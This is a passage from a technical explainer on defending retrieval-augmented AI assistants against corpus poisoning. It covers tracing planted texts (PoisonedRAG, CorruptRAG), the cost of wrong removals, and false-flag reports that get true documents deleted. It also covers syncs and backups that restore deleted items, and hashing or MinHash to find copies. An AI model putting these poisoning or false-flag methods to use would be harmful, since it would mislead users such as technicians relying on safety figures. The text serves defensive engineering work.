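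RAGCharacter hides part of the logged prompt, runs the model again and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. As a shortcut, it first hides only the wrong answer's words in the highest-ranked chunk that contains them. If that fails, it hides whole chunks, one at a time, to find the most influential one. It then does the same with sentences and phrases inside that chunk, and finally cuts the most influential phrase down to the shortest stretch that still removes the wrong answer when hidden. Each round covers at most five chunks, five sentences and twelve phrases, and the search runs for up to three rounds.

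In Cui and Liu's worked example, an assistant names Sydney as the capital of Australia. One retrieved chunk correctly names Canberra, one mentions Sydney but says it is not the capital, and one contains the planted claim. Hiding each chunk in turn identifies the third as responsible, and hiding its sentences identifies "Australia's capital is Sydney" as the source. A search for the word "Sydney" would also have returned the harmless second chunk.

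Cui and Liu scored the overlap between marked and planted characters from 0 to 1. Against black-box PoisonedRAG, RAGCharacter averaged 0.88 on Natural Questions and 0.81 on MS MARCO across six models. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin scored far lower, mainly because they return whole chunks. When Cui and Liu adapted them to mark passages, the two methods reached 0.36 and 0.45 on Natural Questions. All these scores cover only wrong answers that matched a planted claim in the prompt. On MS MARCO, they exclude 60% to 68% of GPT-4o-mini's responses, in which the model declined to answer or gave an answer that matched no planted claim.

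RAGCharacter searches only the logged prompt. In the pump example, it could find the bulletin's false sentence but would miss the partner's version, which ranked fourth and never reached the model. The operator could use the log to see what the model read, then use RAGForensics or RAGOrigin to look further down the ranking. Hiding a sentence in a logged prompt doesn't change the corpus, so someone still has to correct or remove the file.

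### What a missed item and a wrongly removed item cost

Suppose technicians ask about the pump's pressure limit 50 times in a month, and the model gives the false figure 40% of the time when the prompt contains one false chunk and the manual page. That rate is within the 30% to 66% range for a single PoisonedRAG text on recent models. If the prompt contains only one figure, the model repeats it, and if the prompt contains none, the model answers "I don't know".

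| Mistake in the removal list | Answers of 9 bar | Answers of 6 bar | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Partner's version missed | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Manual page wrongly removed | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Failing to remove the partner's version is dangerous because the 20 wrong answers look like any others. Removing the manual page affects more questions, including any others that the page used to answer, but technicians will notice that the assistant has stopped answering. Making both mistakes does more harm than their separate effects suggest, because the manual page is no longer there to compete with the partner's version in retrieval.

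The benchmark shows the same effect in reverse. When Zhang and colleagues added five relevant texts per question to Natural Questions, the success rate of the rewritten CorruptRAG attack fell from 88% to 50%, and adding more lowered it to 20%. A planted text may therefore do little harm while the corpus holds many correct pages on the same question, but become effective after a careless clean-up removes them.

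Small error rates also add up. If each trace examines 20 clean texts and wrongly flags 3% of them, 100 traces will remove about 60 clean texts. Many of those will be closely related to questions users ask, since that is how they became candidates.

### False reports, quarantine and review

All three tracing systems rely on honest error reports. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGOrigin is open to false-flag attacks, in which someone reports invented errors to have true documents deleted. For example, a user could falsely report that the assistant's answer of 6 bar was wrong. RAGOrigin would then look for the texts that make "6 bar" likely, and the manual page would score highest. RAGForensics would probably flag the page as well, since it prompts the model to ignore whether the answer is correct.

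If the operator deletes flagged texts automatically, any user can delete documents through the feedback button, even without permission to edit the corpus. Someone who has planted a false text could flag the correct pages that compete with it to get them deleted.

A log of past answers exposes reports of answers that the assistant never gave, but it can't show that a genuine answer of 6 bar was correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that a person verify the results before anyone deletes a document. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the corpus, such as the plate on the pump or a call to the manufacturer, because a planted bulletin can be as convincing as a real one.

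When reports are honest, the reviewer should have few texts to check. If a trace covers five planted and 20 clean texts, RAGOrigin's error rates imply that it would list between five and six texts on average, and that at most about one in nine of those would be clean.

The operator quarantines the flagged chunks to give the reviewer time, taking them out of search but keeping them and their metadata so that they can be restored. This prevents a false report from causing permanent loss, but the attacker still succeeds while the manual page is out of search. Cui and Liu point out that quarantining whole chunks also withholds the correct material in them.

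The factory could therefore quarantine the bulletin at once, because the manual page still answers the question. But a chunk that is the only source for a safety limit should stay in search until someone has checked it, perhaps with a warning on any answer that uses it. If the report is true, that delay exposes technicians to the wrong figure for longer, so the factory should check such reports first.

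### Planted texts that nobody has triggered

Tracing finds the texts behind a reported answer, but other planted texts may target questions that nobody has asked yet. If an attacker planted five texts for each of 20 questions and users have reported wrong answers to three of them, a perfect trace finds 15 texts and leaves 85 in the corpus.

RAGOrigin's tests included a similar case, in which several attackers had poisoned different questions but users reported only one wrong answer. It accurately identified the texts behind that answer, which was all the test required. Two attackers could also plant different false figures for the same pump. Removing every text that gives 9 bar might then lead the system to answer 12 bar, the other attacker's figure.

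Some attacks are hard to trace. Neither RAGForensics nor RAGOrigin handles untargeted poisoning, where the planted texts cause varying errors instead of one chosen answer. Poisoning can also go unnoticed when a model declines to answer, because users may not think to report an assistant that says it doesn't know. In Cui and Liu's tests, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 88% to 97% of the poisoned questions.

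The texts found by a trace can lead to others. If the bulletin came from one account or feed, the operator can review everything else from that source, and a search for near-copies may find reworded versions. The factory can also ask the assistant for the limits of all its other pumps and compare the answers with the manufacturers' figures, to catch wrong answers caused by planted texts before a technician sees them.

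## How synchronisation with upstream sources brings deleted items back

The operator deletes the chunks on the reviewed list, and for the rest of the day the assistant answers 6 bar. The scheduled sync runs overnight, and in the morning the assistant answers 9 bar again, although nobody has attacked the system again. The sync restores the deleted chunks because it makes the index match the bucket, which still holds the bulletin.

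In its simplest form, a sync follows this procedure:

```
for each item in source:
    if item is not in index:     add it
    else if item has changed:    replace its chunks
for each item in index:
    if item is not in source:    remove its chunks
```

Over three nights, this procedure treats the bulletin as follows.

| Night | What someone did that day | In the bucket | In the index | Action of the sync |
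|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saved the bulletin to the bucket | Yes | No | Adds it |
| 2 | Deleted its rows from the index | Yes | No | Adds it |
| 3 | Deleted the file from the bucket | No | Yes | Removes its chunks |

On nights 1 and 2 the procedure receives the same input, a file in the bucket with no rows in the index. The input doesn't show why the rows are missing, so the procedure takes the same action both times.

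Balasubramaniam and Pierce (1998) call this the insert/delete ambiguity in *What is a File Synchronizer?*, and it was already a classic problem then. In their example, two computers start with copies of a folder that contains files a and b. Someone then adds file c on the first computer and deletes a on the second. The first computer now has a, b and c, while the second has only b. Both a and c are present on one side and missing on the other, so comparing the current contents doesn't show that c was added and a was deleted.

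File synchronisers avoid this problem by keeping a third list. *A simple synchronization algorithm* describes a "status" list of the items present after the previous sync. On night 2 the bulletin would be in the bucket and on the status list but not in the index, so someone must have deleted it from the index. A two-way synchroniser would then delete the file from the bucket too.

The sync that fills a retrieval corpus usually runs in one direction, from the source to the index, so it treats a row missing from the index as a discrepancy to repair. The algorithm also drops an item's identifier from the status list once the item has disappeared from both the source and the index. If someone saves the bulletin to the bucket again a month later, it therefore counts as new. If the operator loses the list, every file in the bucket but not in the index also counts as new.

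### Deleted from the index but still in the source

AWS's warning that a later sync may reintroduce a directly deleted document concerns exactly the situation on night 2. For its Bedrock knowledge bases, AWS distinguishes four sync scenarios:

| What the sync finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| No changes | Skips the document |
| Changed content or metadata | Parses, chunks, embeds and indexes the document again |
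| A new document | Ingests only that document |
| A deleted document | Removes it from the vector store |

None of these rows clearly covers a file that is unchanged in the bucket but missing from the index. AWS's *Ingest changes directly into a knowledge base* explains that a sync scans each document in the source, checks whether the vector store already has it, and indexes it if not. By that description, Bedrock would index the deleted file again, although the first row could suggest that it skips the file and the deletion holds.

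Kanno (2026), in *I tried direct ingestion of Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Base*, tested most of this sequence by hand. Kanno uploaded a short text to a bucket, ingested it, and got an answer based on it. After a direct deletion, the knowledge base could no longer answer the question. Kanno says the next sync will ingest the file again, but the trial ended before that sync, so it confirms only that the deletion works at first.

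AWS's documentation makes it easy to assume that deleting a document from a knowledge base also deletes the source file. *DeleteKnowledgeBaseDocuments* describes the command as deleting documents "from a data source", but a file in an S3 bucket stays where it is. The description is accurate for a custom data source, where the customer submits documents directly and there is no bucket. Deleting a document there removes it from both the data source and the knowledge base, and no sync follows that could restore it.

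Customers of AWS's newer Managed Knowledge Base used to start each sync themselves or build their own scheduler. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base now supports automatic sync scheduling* (2026) announced daily, weekly and monthly schedules in September 2026. With a monthly schedule, the deleted bulletin could be missing for four weeks and then reappear without anyone touching the system. An operator who checked the answer a week after the deletion would find nothing wrong.

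Some systems delay the return even longer, because they look for changes in the source rather than gaps in the index. Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* explains that the Azure AI Search indexer, the program that fills the index from storage, relies on each file's last-modified time. If an operator deletes the bulletin's rows but leaves the file alone, the timestamp stays the same and the indexer doesn't process the file again. But resaving just the file's metadata updates the timestamp, and the indexer then does process it. A colleague who edits labels in the storage account months later could therefore bring back the 9 bar figure.

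LangChain, an open-source framework for building applications on language models, can produce a similar delay. Its indexing function keeps a record manager, a separate table of what it has already written to the vector store, with a content hash for each entry. If the operator deletes rows in the vector store without updating that table, the next run finds the bulletin's entries in the table and skips the file. The function's force_update option writes documents even if the table already lists them, and LangChain's documentation recommends it for re-indexing with new embeddings. If the factory used this option when it changed its embedding model, the bulletin would come back.

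### Deleted from the source but still in the index

The opposite failure occurs when an item is deleted from the source but remains in the index. The wrong answer then persists even though the operator can open the bucket and see that the file is gone, whereas it stops and later returns if the source still holds the item. A sync removes the orphaned rows only if it checks for deletions.

Azure AI Search does not look for them unless the customer has set up a deletion policy, and Microsoft prescribes a fixed order for removing files:

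1. Mark the file as deleted without erasing it. This can be a metadata field such as "IsDeleted", or the "soft delete" feature of Azure's Blob Storage, which keeps a deleted file for a set period.
2. Run the indexer, which finds the mark and removes the document from the index.
3. Erase the file itself.

If someone erases the file first, the indexer has no mark to find. With the soft-delete feature, the retention period must also be much longer than the interval between indexer runs. For example, if the indexer runs every Sunday and storage keeps deleted files for five days, a bulletin that the operator deletes on Monday is erased on Saturday, and Sunday's run finds nothing to act on.

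The policy must also be in place before the indexer's first run. If the customer adds it later, documents whose files had already been deleted stay in the index, even after the indexer is reset. Microsoft suggests building a new index with a new indexer in that case. Neither method of detecting deletions works for one-to-many indexing, where one file produces several search documents, although the parent-child chunking described earlier supports a deletion policy.

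Users have encountered these limits. In *Does deletion of a document in blob will delete the documents data*, lakshmi (2024) reports deleting a file, then resetting and rerunning the indexer, and still getting answers from the deleted document, as expected from an indexer without a deletion policy. *Document not deleted when Blob is removed using Indexers*, by Greentree, describes a setup in which one indexer split files into chunks and another indexed the chunks. Deleted files disappeared from the first index but remained in the final one. In *How to do file deletion tracking for Azure AI Search*, a customer with about 1,800 files objected to having to edit a metadata field on each file before deleting it.

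The operator has to delete existing orphans by key. Microsoft recommends running a search to find the keys, which for chunks are often long generated strings. The service returns the success code 200 even for a key that isn't in the index, so a deletion with a mistyped key appears to succeed.

In Glean's search software for companies, whether a crawl deletes documents depends on its type. According to Glean's *Indexing modes*, a full crawl fetches everything in scope and deletes any indexed document that it did not find. An incremental crawl fetches only what has changed since a given time, adds or updates those records, and deletes nothing. Glean says incremental crawls commonly run every 15 to 60 minutes and full crawls every night or every week. If the full crawl runs each weekend, a file that the operator deletes at the source on Monday may continue to supply answers until then. If the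 operator deleted a document only from the index, incremental crawls would not restore it unless the source file changed, but the next full crawl would.

A default in Glean's developer kit can cause both problems at once. The kit does not store the time of the last crawl, so unless the developer adds this feature, an "incremental" run has no start time and fetches everything. It then uploads every document again, including those the operator deleted from the index, but still removes no orphans.

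LangChain gives developers a choice of four cleanup modes, which differ in what they remove and when.

| Mode | Old chunks of a changed file | Chunks of a file deleted at the source | When it cleans up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Kept | Kept | Never |
| incremental | Removed | Kept | Continuously during the run |
| scoped_full | Removed | Kept | At the end of the run |
| full | Removed | Removed | At the end of the run |

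The incremental and scoped_full modes delete outdated chunks only from sources that appear in the current run. A deleted file doesn't appear, so its chunks stay in the store. LangChain's tutorial gives an example with two one-word documents. After one of them is deleted, a run in full mode reports one document skipped and one deleted. A run with no documents changes nothing in incremental mode but clears the whole store in full mode.

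In the incremental and scoped_full modes, overwriting a file is therefore more effective than deleting it. If the factory replaced the bulletin's text with a one-line withdrawal notice at the same path, the next run would write one new chunk and remove the five old ones. Deleting the file would leave all five in the index. In every mode that replaces old chunks, a search during the run may return both old and new versions, and this overlap lasts longest in the two modes that clean up at the end.

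Deletions by outside publishers also create orphans. ACLED, which publishes data on political violence and protest around the world, updates its dataset every week and sometimes deletes events, for example because they turn out to be duplicates. ACLED's *Deleted endpoint* (2025) explains that a downloaded copy gradually diverges from the current dataset unless the user also fetches the list of deleted event numbers and removes those events. A corpus updated only with a publisher's new and changed records would miss such deletions, and many publishers offer no list of them.

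### Incomplete crawls that delete good documents

Full crawls remove orphans, but running only full crawls is risky because they treat every document they failed to fetch as deleted. In Glean's example, a temporary error makes the source return only 12 of 10,000 pages. If the program processes this as a complete crawl, Glean deletes the other 9,988 documents. An empty crawl that finishes successfully deletes everything. LangChain likewise warns that in full mode the loader must return the entire dataset.

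Glean describes such a loss as unrecoverable. That seems too strong if the source still holds the documents, because the next complete crawl would add them again. But until then, a failed crawl of the factory's bucket could remove the manual pages and leave only the partner's version, which has its own feed.

The first protection, which Glean advises, is to make the program stop with an error when it has fetched only part of the source. AWS's *Connect a data source* describes a second, optional protection for managed knowledge bases. If a sync would delete more than a set share of the indexed documents, 15% by default, the sync skips its delete phase.

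That limit would have stopped the deletion of 9,988 documents out of 10,000, but it would also stop a legitimate clean-up. If the factory found that a supplier's account had been compromised and deleted that supplier's 2,000 files from a source of 10,000, 20% of the documents would be missing and the sync would remove none of them. The AI system would keep using their chunks in answers. The operator would have to raise the limit for that sync, or delete the files in batches of less than 15% of the documents and run a sync after each batch.

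### Other ways back into the corpus

The partner's feed is a second source of the 9 bar claim, so it can restore the claim even if the operator has removed the bulletin from both the bucket and the index. Marketing databases have the same problem. *Preventing Re Sync of Deleted Records from Marketo* (2026), written by a user of Adobe's marketing software, describes a customer database fed by three sources, one of which is Marketo. After Marketo deletes a customer's record, the same profile may arrive from one of the other two sources, and the database then sends it back to Marketo.

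Some retrieval systems restore items deliberately. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a system that extracts entities, such as people and products, from documents and links them in a graph. When the last document that mentions an entity disappears, the system marks the entity as dormant and leaves it out of searches. If a later document mentions the entity, the system restores it. This is useful for a pump whose manual is being replaced, but it could also restore an invented disease like bixonimania, even if the later document is a notice retracting the hoax.

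Many systems pass new documents through a queue between the source and the loader, and replaying that queue can bring deleted items back. Suppose the partner's bulletin goes through the queue on Monday, and the operator deletes its chunks directly from the index on Wednesday. On Thursday, the factory recovers from an outage by replaying the week's messages. The replay includes Monday's message but not Wednesday's deletion, which never went through the queue, so the loader adds the bulletin to the index again.

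Smaller replays are routine. Glean recommends overlapping incremental crawls slightly, to avoid missing changes at the boundary, and recording progress only after a successful run. After a failure, the next run therefore covers the same period again. This repetition can restore a document that the operator has just deleted, although Glean notes that it makes no difference to the reader if the document is still in the index.

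A database's own recovery log is less likely to bring a deleted item back than synchronisation with an upstream source. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) point out in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* that the transaction log of Elasticsearch, a widely used open-source search engine, can retain a deleted item's contents for some time. This matters for privacy, but the log also records deletions, so replaying all of it in order should leave the item deleted.

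Restoring a backup can bring deleted items back. Elasticsearch has no command for removing selected items from a snapshot, its form of backup. Sun and colleagues had to restore the snapshot on a separate server, delete the items there and create a new snapshot. With 36 million documents (33 gigabytes) from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, restoring and re-creating the snapshot each took about 12 minutes. At that rate, cleaning 30 nightly snapshots would take 12 hours. That may be worth doing for personal data. For the pump bulletin, it is probably simpler to leave the snapshots alone and repeat the deletion after any restore, as long as someone still has a list of what to delete.

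*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of RAG systems that take in new documents continuously, requires a record of each revoked item. It states that restores and rebuilds must respect this record for as long as any snapshot or export still contains the item.

A restore can also leave an index that no longer matches the records the sync relies on. LangChain tells developers not to use its indexing function with a store that already contains material from elsewhere, because the record manager has no entries for that material. A restored index can have the same problem. If LangChain removed the bulletin's entries from the record manager when the file disappeared, and the operator then restores only the index, the bulletin's rows return without their entries, and even full mode would probably never remove them.

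Some operators rebuild the whole index from the source files instead of tracking individual changes. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a RAG assistant for researchers who submit protein structures to the Protein Data Bank. When the hash of any source document changes, the system rebuilds the entire vector store and swaps it in without downtime. An optional job fetches updates from Google Drive every 15 minutes. Each rebuild removes orphaned entries, because the new store contains only what is in the current files. However, an item deleted only from the store returns at the next rebuild, which can be triggered by a change as small as a corrected typo in an unrelated document.

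### When deleting at the source is enough

The obvious remedy is to delete the file from the bucket. It works against some of these routes but not others.

| Way back | Does deleting the file from the bucket stop it? |
|---|---|
| Next sync from the bucket | Yes |
| Second source | No |
| Replayed queue | Not if the messages contain the text itself |
| Restored backup | Not at first, but a later sync that checks for deletions may remove the item |
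| Rebuild from raw files | Yes, if the rebuild reads the current bucket and not an old archive |

If the operator controls an item's only source, deleting the item there is usually enough, as long as the next sync succeeds and removes items it no longer finds. In *us-east-1 rag chat knowledge not refreshing after S3 file deletion* (2025), a Bedrock customer found that an assistant's knowledge did not change after files were deleted from the bucket. The problem began around 20 October, and the customer reported a successful sync on 23 October.

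An operator who doesn't want to wait for the sync can also delete the rows directly. But if they delete the rows first and a sync starts before the file is gone, the sync adds the bulletin again, so with Bedrock it is safer to delete the file first and the rows immediately afterwards. With Azure, deleting the file first would create an orphan, so the operator should mark the file, delete the rows by key, run the indexer and only then erase the file.

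Sometimes the factory needs to keep the file, such as a superseded manual that it must retain as a record, or evidence in an investigation. The operator can then move the file to a folder that the sync does not read. A sync that checks for deletions will remove the file's chunks as if it had been erased.

The bucket may also be receiving its files from another system. If the engineering department's document system exports its contents to the bucket every night, the export will put the bulletin back before the sync starts. The operator has to trace the file to the system where someone first entered it, which may belong to another company.

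When someone else owns the source, the factory can ask the owner to withdraw the item but can't force them to or control how long it takes. The factory could stop using the partner's feed altogether, but it would then lose every true document in the feed. Xu and colleagues advise operators to choose the narrowest scope the evidence justifies: the whole source if its owner's credentials are compromised, a batch if one delivery is suspect, and a single item only if the problem is confined to it.

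The remaining option is to leave the source unchanged and reject the item when it is imported. Importers of other kinds of data have done this for years. In *syncing deleted events* (2016), a support employee for the website plugin The Events Calendar explains that when a user deletes an imported event, the plugin keeps it but marks it as deleted, so that later imports from the same calendar skip it. MISP, a platform on which organisations share information about cyberattacks, automatically blocklists deleted events so that no one can add them again. Blocking an event that is already in the system does not remove it, so an operator still needs to both delete and block it.

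These refusals work as long as the item comes back under the same identifier. If the partner withdraws record 4471 and reissues the bulletin as record 4498, or rewords it slightly in the next edition, a block on the old number will let it through.

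## Naming the item so that every copy can be found

To delete the bulletin, an operator has to specify which rows to delete, either by listing their identifiers or by giving a search, such as "delete whatever matches 'pump pressure limit 9 bar'". A search misses some false rows and deletes true ones, though it saves the operator from having to track down the copies first.

### Why a search makes a poor removal order

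With a vector search, the operator has to choose how many of the top results to delete. In the ranking from the tracing example, the bulletin's two false chunks come first, then the manual page with the correct figure of 6 bar, then the partner's version. Deleting the top two rows leaves the partner's version in place, while deleting the top four removes every false figure but also the manual page. The bulletin's other three chunks are not among the first six results.

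A keyword search for "9 bar" returns a list with a definite end, but it misses "nine bar" and "900 kPa". It also returns the data sheet of another pump that can run at 9 bar, and a warning never to run this pump at 9 bar.

*Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, by Broder, Glassman and colleagues, described the same problem in 1997. Many websites had copied a US Federal Trade Commission ruling on consumer credit, with slight local changes. If the ruling changed, the commission would want to notify all of these sites, but a query wide enough to cover every variation would also return many irrelevant pages.

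Search results also change with the corpus, so a command that deletes whatever a search returns may remove different rows on Tuesday from those a reviewer approved on Monday. A list of identifiers stays fixed. To delete documents from Amazon's Bedrock service, an operator must identify each one by its storage address or, for a custom data source, its document ID, according to AWS's *delete_knowledge_base_documents*. The possible replies include NOT_FOUND, which can alert the operator to a mistyped address. Searching is still useful for finding candidates, as long as someone reviews the results and records their identifiers.

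### Row numbers, chunk keys and addresses

A database's internal row number identifies exactly one row, but rebuilding the index can give every row a new number. The old number may then belong to a page about a different machine.

Chunk keys are not a reliable way to find text after a document is re-chunked. *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (Le Huy, Nguyen and Dang, 2026) compares nine ways of splitting documents, including by fixed windows, paragraph breaks and changes of topic, and most of them put the boundaries in different places. If the keys contain a random hash, as Microsoft's do, an old key stops matching. Keys made from a file name and a position are riskier because an old key may still match a chunk that now contains different text.

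For example, the bulletin's false sentence is near token 1,000, which puts it in chunks 2 and 3 under the original settings. If the factory switches to 1,200-token chunks without overlap, the sentence moves to chunk 1, the second half of the bulletin becomes chunk 2, and there is no chunk 3. An old order to delete chunks 2 and 3 then removes only the second half and leaves the false figure in the index.

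The file's path identifies the whole document, so re-chunking the text or changing the embedding model doesn't affect it. But the path stops working if someone moves or renames the file. Web addresses have the same problem. Broder and colleagues discussed a proposed remedy, a permanent name that a name server translates into the current address, but said that progress towards such names had been slow. A path can also lead to the wrong text. If someone saves a corrected bulletin at the same path, a deletion order that gives only the path will delete the correction.

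A publisher's identifier, such as the partner's record number or the DOI of a journal article, doesn't depend on where the factory keeps its copy. But it won't match the text if the publisher reissues it under a new number, and it doesn't cover copies from other publishers. An order listing only the identifiers of the bixonimania preprints would not remove the *Cureus* paper that cited them. If a publisher corrects a record without changing its number, an order listing that number also removes the corrected text.

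### Content hashes

A content hash is computed from the text itself, so it stays the same when a file moves, and identical copies from different sources share it. Schelpe (2026) points out in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that indexes filled from several sources often hold the same text under different identifiers.

Changing one character changes the hash completely, so an extra space or a different PDF converter is enough to hide a copy. Broder and colleagues handled these small differences by converting each text to a standard form, without formatting or capital letters, before computing a fingerprint. Standardizing the text doesn't help find a copy in which someone has changed a word.

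Re-chunking a file changes the hashes of its chunks but not the hash of the whole file. One of the nine methods that Le Huy and colleagues compared adds a short header, such as the document's title, to every chunk. If the system includes that header when it hashes each chunk, changing the title changes the hash of every chunk in the document.

With a sound hash function, two different texts practically never share a hash, so the risk of wrong removals comes from harmless text that the poisoned item shares with genuine documents. If one of the bulletin's chunks contains only the manufacturer's standard safety notice, deleting every row with that hash also removes the notice from genuine manuals.

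### LangChain's keys

LangChain's indexing function uses hashes as row keys, but its default settings lose some of their advantages. It computes each key as follows:

key = H(H(text) + H(metadata))

H is the hash function, and the plus sign joins two strings end to end. Suppose someone changes the responsible department in a chunk's metadata from "Maintenance" to "Plant maintenance". The next run computes a new key even though the text is unchanged, so an order with the old key no longer matches the current row.

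LangChain's *How to reindex data to keep your vectorstore in-sync* also tells developers to record each document's source in its metadata. The same text from the bucket and from the partner's feed therefore gets different keys, and a search for one key won't find the other copy. The benefit is that deleting a safety notice under the bulletin's key doesn't delete the same notice from the manuals.

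According to LangChain's reference page, users are "not able to specify the uid of the document", meaning its unique identifier. But the same page shows that, since version 0.3.66, developers can get around this by supplying their own function through the key_encoder setting. LangChain's source code uses the function's result as the key.

Changing the encoder gives existing texts new keys, so LangChain tells developers to change the index at the same time to avoid duplicates. This applies even to replacing the default hash algorithm, SHA-1. LangChain advises against using SHA-1 in new applications because an attacker could construct two different texts with the same hash.

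An operator who uses default keys can still look up rows by source, because LangChain's record manager stores a source ID with each key. In one of the guide's examples, the text of "kitty.txt" changes from "kitty" to "kitty updated". Without automatic cleanup, both versions stay in the database under different keys but with the same source, so a lookup by source finds both.

That lookup has the same weaknesses as a path. It may also be inaccurate because, according to LangChain's *api* page, a write to the record manager can succeed while the matching write to the vector store fails. The operator should check the list against the rows in the store.

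### Near-duplicate fingerprints

MinHash is a fingerprint designed to survive small edits. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, set out the idea behind it in 1997. It starts by breaking a text into shingles, which are overlapping sequences of w words. With w = 2, "the pump may run at 9 bar" has six shingles, from "the pump" to "9 bar". The resemblance of two texts A and B is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of different shingles in the two together:

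r(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

Later work usually calls this ratio the Jaccard similarity. If A is the sentence above and B is a copy with "can" in place of "may", they share four of eight shingles, so their resemblance is 0.5.

Comparing the full sets for millions of documents would be slow. MinHash instead puts the shingles in a random order, records which shingle of each text comes first, and repeats this with other random orders. The table shows four of these orders.

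| Shingle | Found in | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the pump | A and B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| run at | A and B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| at 9 | A and B | 7 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 bar | A and B | 1 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| pump may | A | 4 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| may run | A | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| pump can | B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| can run | B | 6 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| **First in A** | | 9 bar | pump may | the pump | run at |
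| **First in B** | | 9 bar | at 9 | the pump | can run |

The texts agree in orders 1 and 3, two of the four, so the estimated resemblance is 0.5. The method works because each of the eight shingles is equally likely to come first, and the texts agree exactly when the first shingle is one they share. They share four of the eight, so the chance of agreement is 4/8, which equals their actual resemblance.

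Four orders happen to give the exact answer here, but a reliable estimate needs more. Broder's original version takes many samples from a single order, and he considered 100 samples reasonable and 200 more than enough. The resulting fingerprint is a few hundred bytes long. Broder explains in *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents* that a search engine can use it to check a newly found page against those it has already indexed.

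MinHash compares wording without accounting for which words matter. The correct sentence, "the pump may run at 6 bar", also shares four of eight shingles with the false one, so it scores as high as the false copy with "can". The partner might write "operators can safely take this unit up to 9 bar". That sentence shares only "9 bar" with the original false sentence, one of 14 shingles, so its resemblance is 0.07.

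Length also matters because one changed word affects up to w shingles, a small share of a long text but a large share of a short one. With five-word shingles and no repetition, changing the 9 to a 6 in the middle of an 800-word chunk leaves a resemblance of 791/801, or 0.99, so an order to delete near-duplicates would remove the corrected bulletin along with the false one. In a 30-word notice, the same edit leaves a resemblance of 21/31, or 0.68, below the common threshold of 0.8.

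If a newsletter quotes the whole notice, the resemblance is close to zero because the newsletter contains so much else. Broder's second measure, containment, is the fraction of the notice's shingles that also appear in the newsletter, which in this case is 1. But he warned that estimates from samples are error-prone when a very short text is inside a much longer one.

Experiments confirm that MinHash catches light edits but misses most paraphrases. *HaloMark* (Sharma, 2026) used it to check whether a text still matched its signed original. On 200 passages, MinHash matched every lightly edited copy but missed 92% of the paraphrases. The average resemblance was 0.86 for the edited copies and 0.30 for the paraphrases.

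Large systems may never compare a paraphrase with its original. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on cleaning training data for language models, divides each document's 112 MinHash values into 14 bands of eight and compares two documents only if at least one whole band is identical. For resemblance s, the chance of a comparison is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is 92% for s = 0.8, 5% for s = 0.5 and 0.1% for s = 0.3.

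How much MinHash adds to exact matching depends on the corpus. In tests on Wikipedia passages, Le Huy and colleagues removed 0.63% of the chunks with exact matching and 0.86% with MinHash. In a set of 13,197 prompts, Schelpe identified 5.81% as duplicates with exact matching and 31.32% with MinHash. These percentages don't show how many of the extra matches were true copies.

### Distance between embeddings

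Embeddings can reveal paraphrases that MinHash misses. For this reason, *DecomposeRL* (2026), a project on checking factual claims, removes near-copies with MinHash and then runs a second pass with embeddings.

Le Huy and colleagues measured how similarity falls as a paraphrase covers less of the original. They kept one chunk fixed and built a second from paraphrases of some of the first chunk's sentences, plus unrelated sentences. The cosine similarity was 0.89 when every sentence was a paraphrase, 0.80 when 80% were, 0.72 when half were and 0.04 when none were. These are averages over only two pairs of topics. Even so, they suggest that a threshold of 0.8 could easily miss a copy of the bulletin that a partner has reworded and extended with a paragraph of their own.

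Lowering the threshold brings in true texts on the same subject, and embeddings are particularly poor at telling numbers apart. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the correct answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The best models did better on some formats, reaching about 70% on numbers such as 0.8. This evidence is indirect, because the test didn't measure the distance between the two answers. Still, a search for texts close to the bulletin will very probably return the 6 bar page too.

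In the Wikipedia test, cosine filtering removed 8.40% of the chunks and lowered the share of relevant text that searches recovered only slightly, from 71.4% to 71.2%. But encyclopedia passages rarely differ by only one number, whereas a factory's manuals for related pumps often do.

Stored vectors and thresholds stop working when the embedding model changes, because distances between vectors from different models are meaningless. Hashing the embedding doesn't help either, since Sharma points out that even routine compression changes the numbers and therefore the hash. The factory should instead re-embed the bulletin's quarantined text with each new model.

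### A row that carries its own identifiers

No single identifier covers every case, so a practical design puts several on each row. The factory assigns a document identifier when it first receives an item and keeps a registry that links this identifier to the source's name for the item. Each row also carries a version, a chunk number and a hash of its text. The values below are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

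| Content | Document | Version | Chunk | Hash | Source's own name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin, 9 bar | D-1042 | 1 | 2 | 8c41 | bulletins/pump-limit.txt |
| Bulletin, 9 bar | D-1042 | 1 | 3 | 05be | bulletins/pump-limit.txt |
| Corrected bulletin, 6 bar | D-1042 | 2 | 2 | e7a9 | bulletins/pump-limit.txt |
| Partner's version, 9 bar | D-1187 | 1 | 1 | 31fd | Partner's record 4471 |
| Manual page, 6 bar | D-0310 | 3 | 12 | b260 | manuals/pump.pdf |

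An order to delete "D-1042, version 1" removes all five chunks of the false bulletin, including the three that the table omits, and leaves the correction in place. The order still works after re-chunking, a change of metadata or a new embedding model, as long as the registry survives. If someone moves the file unchanged, the loader can match the hash of the whole file and add the new path to the existing entry. If someone moves and edits the file at the same time, the loader will treat it as a new document unless a near-duplicate check catches it.

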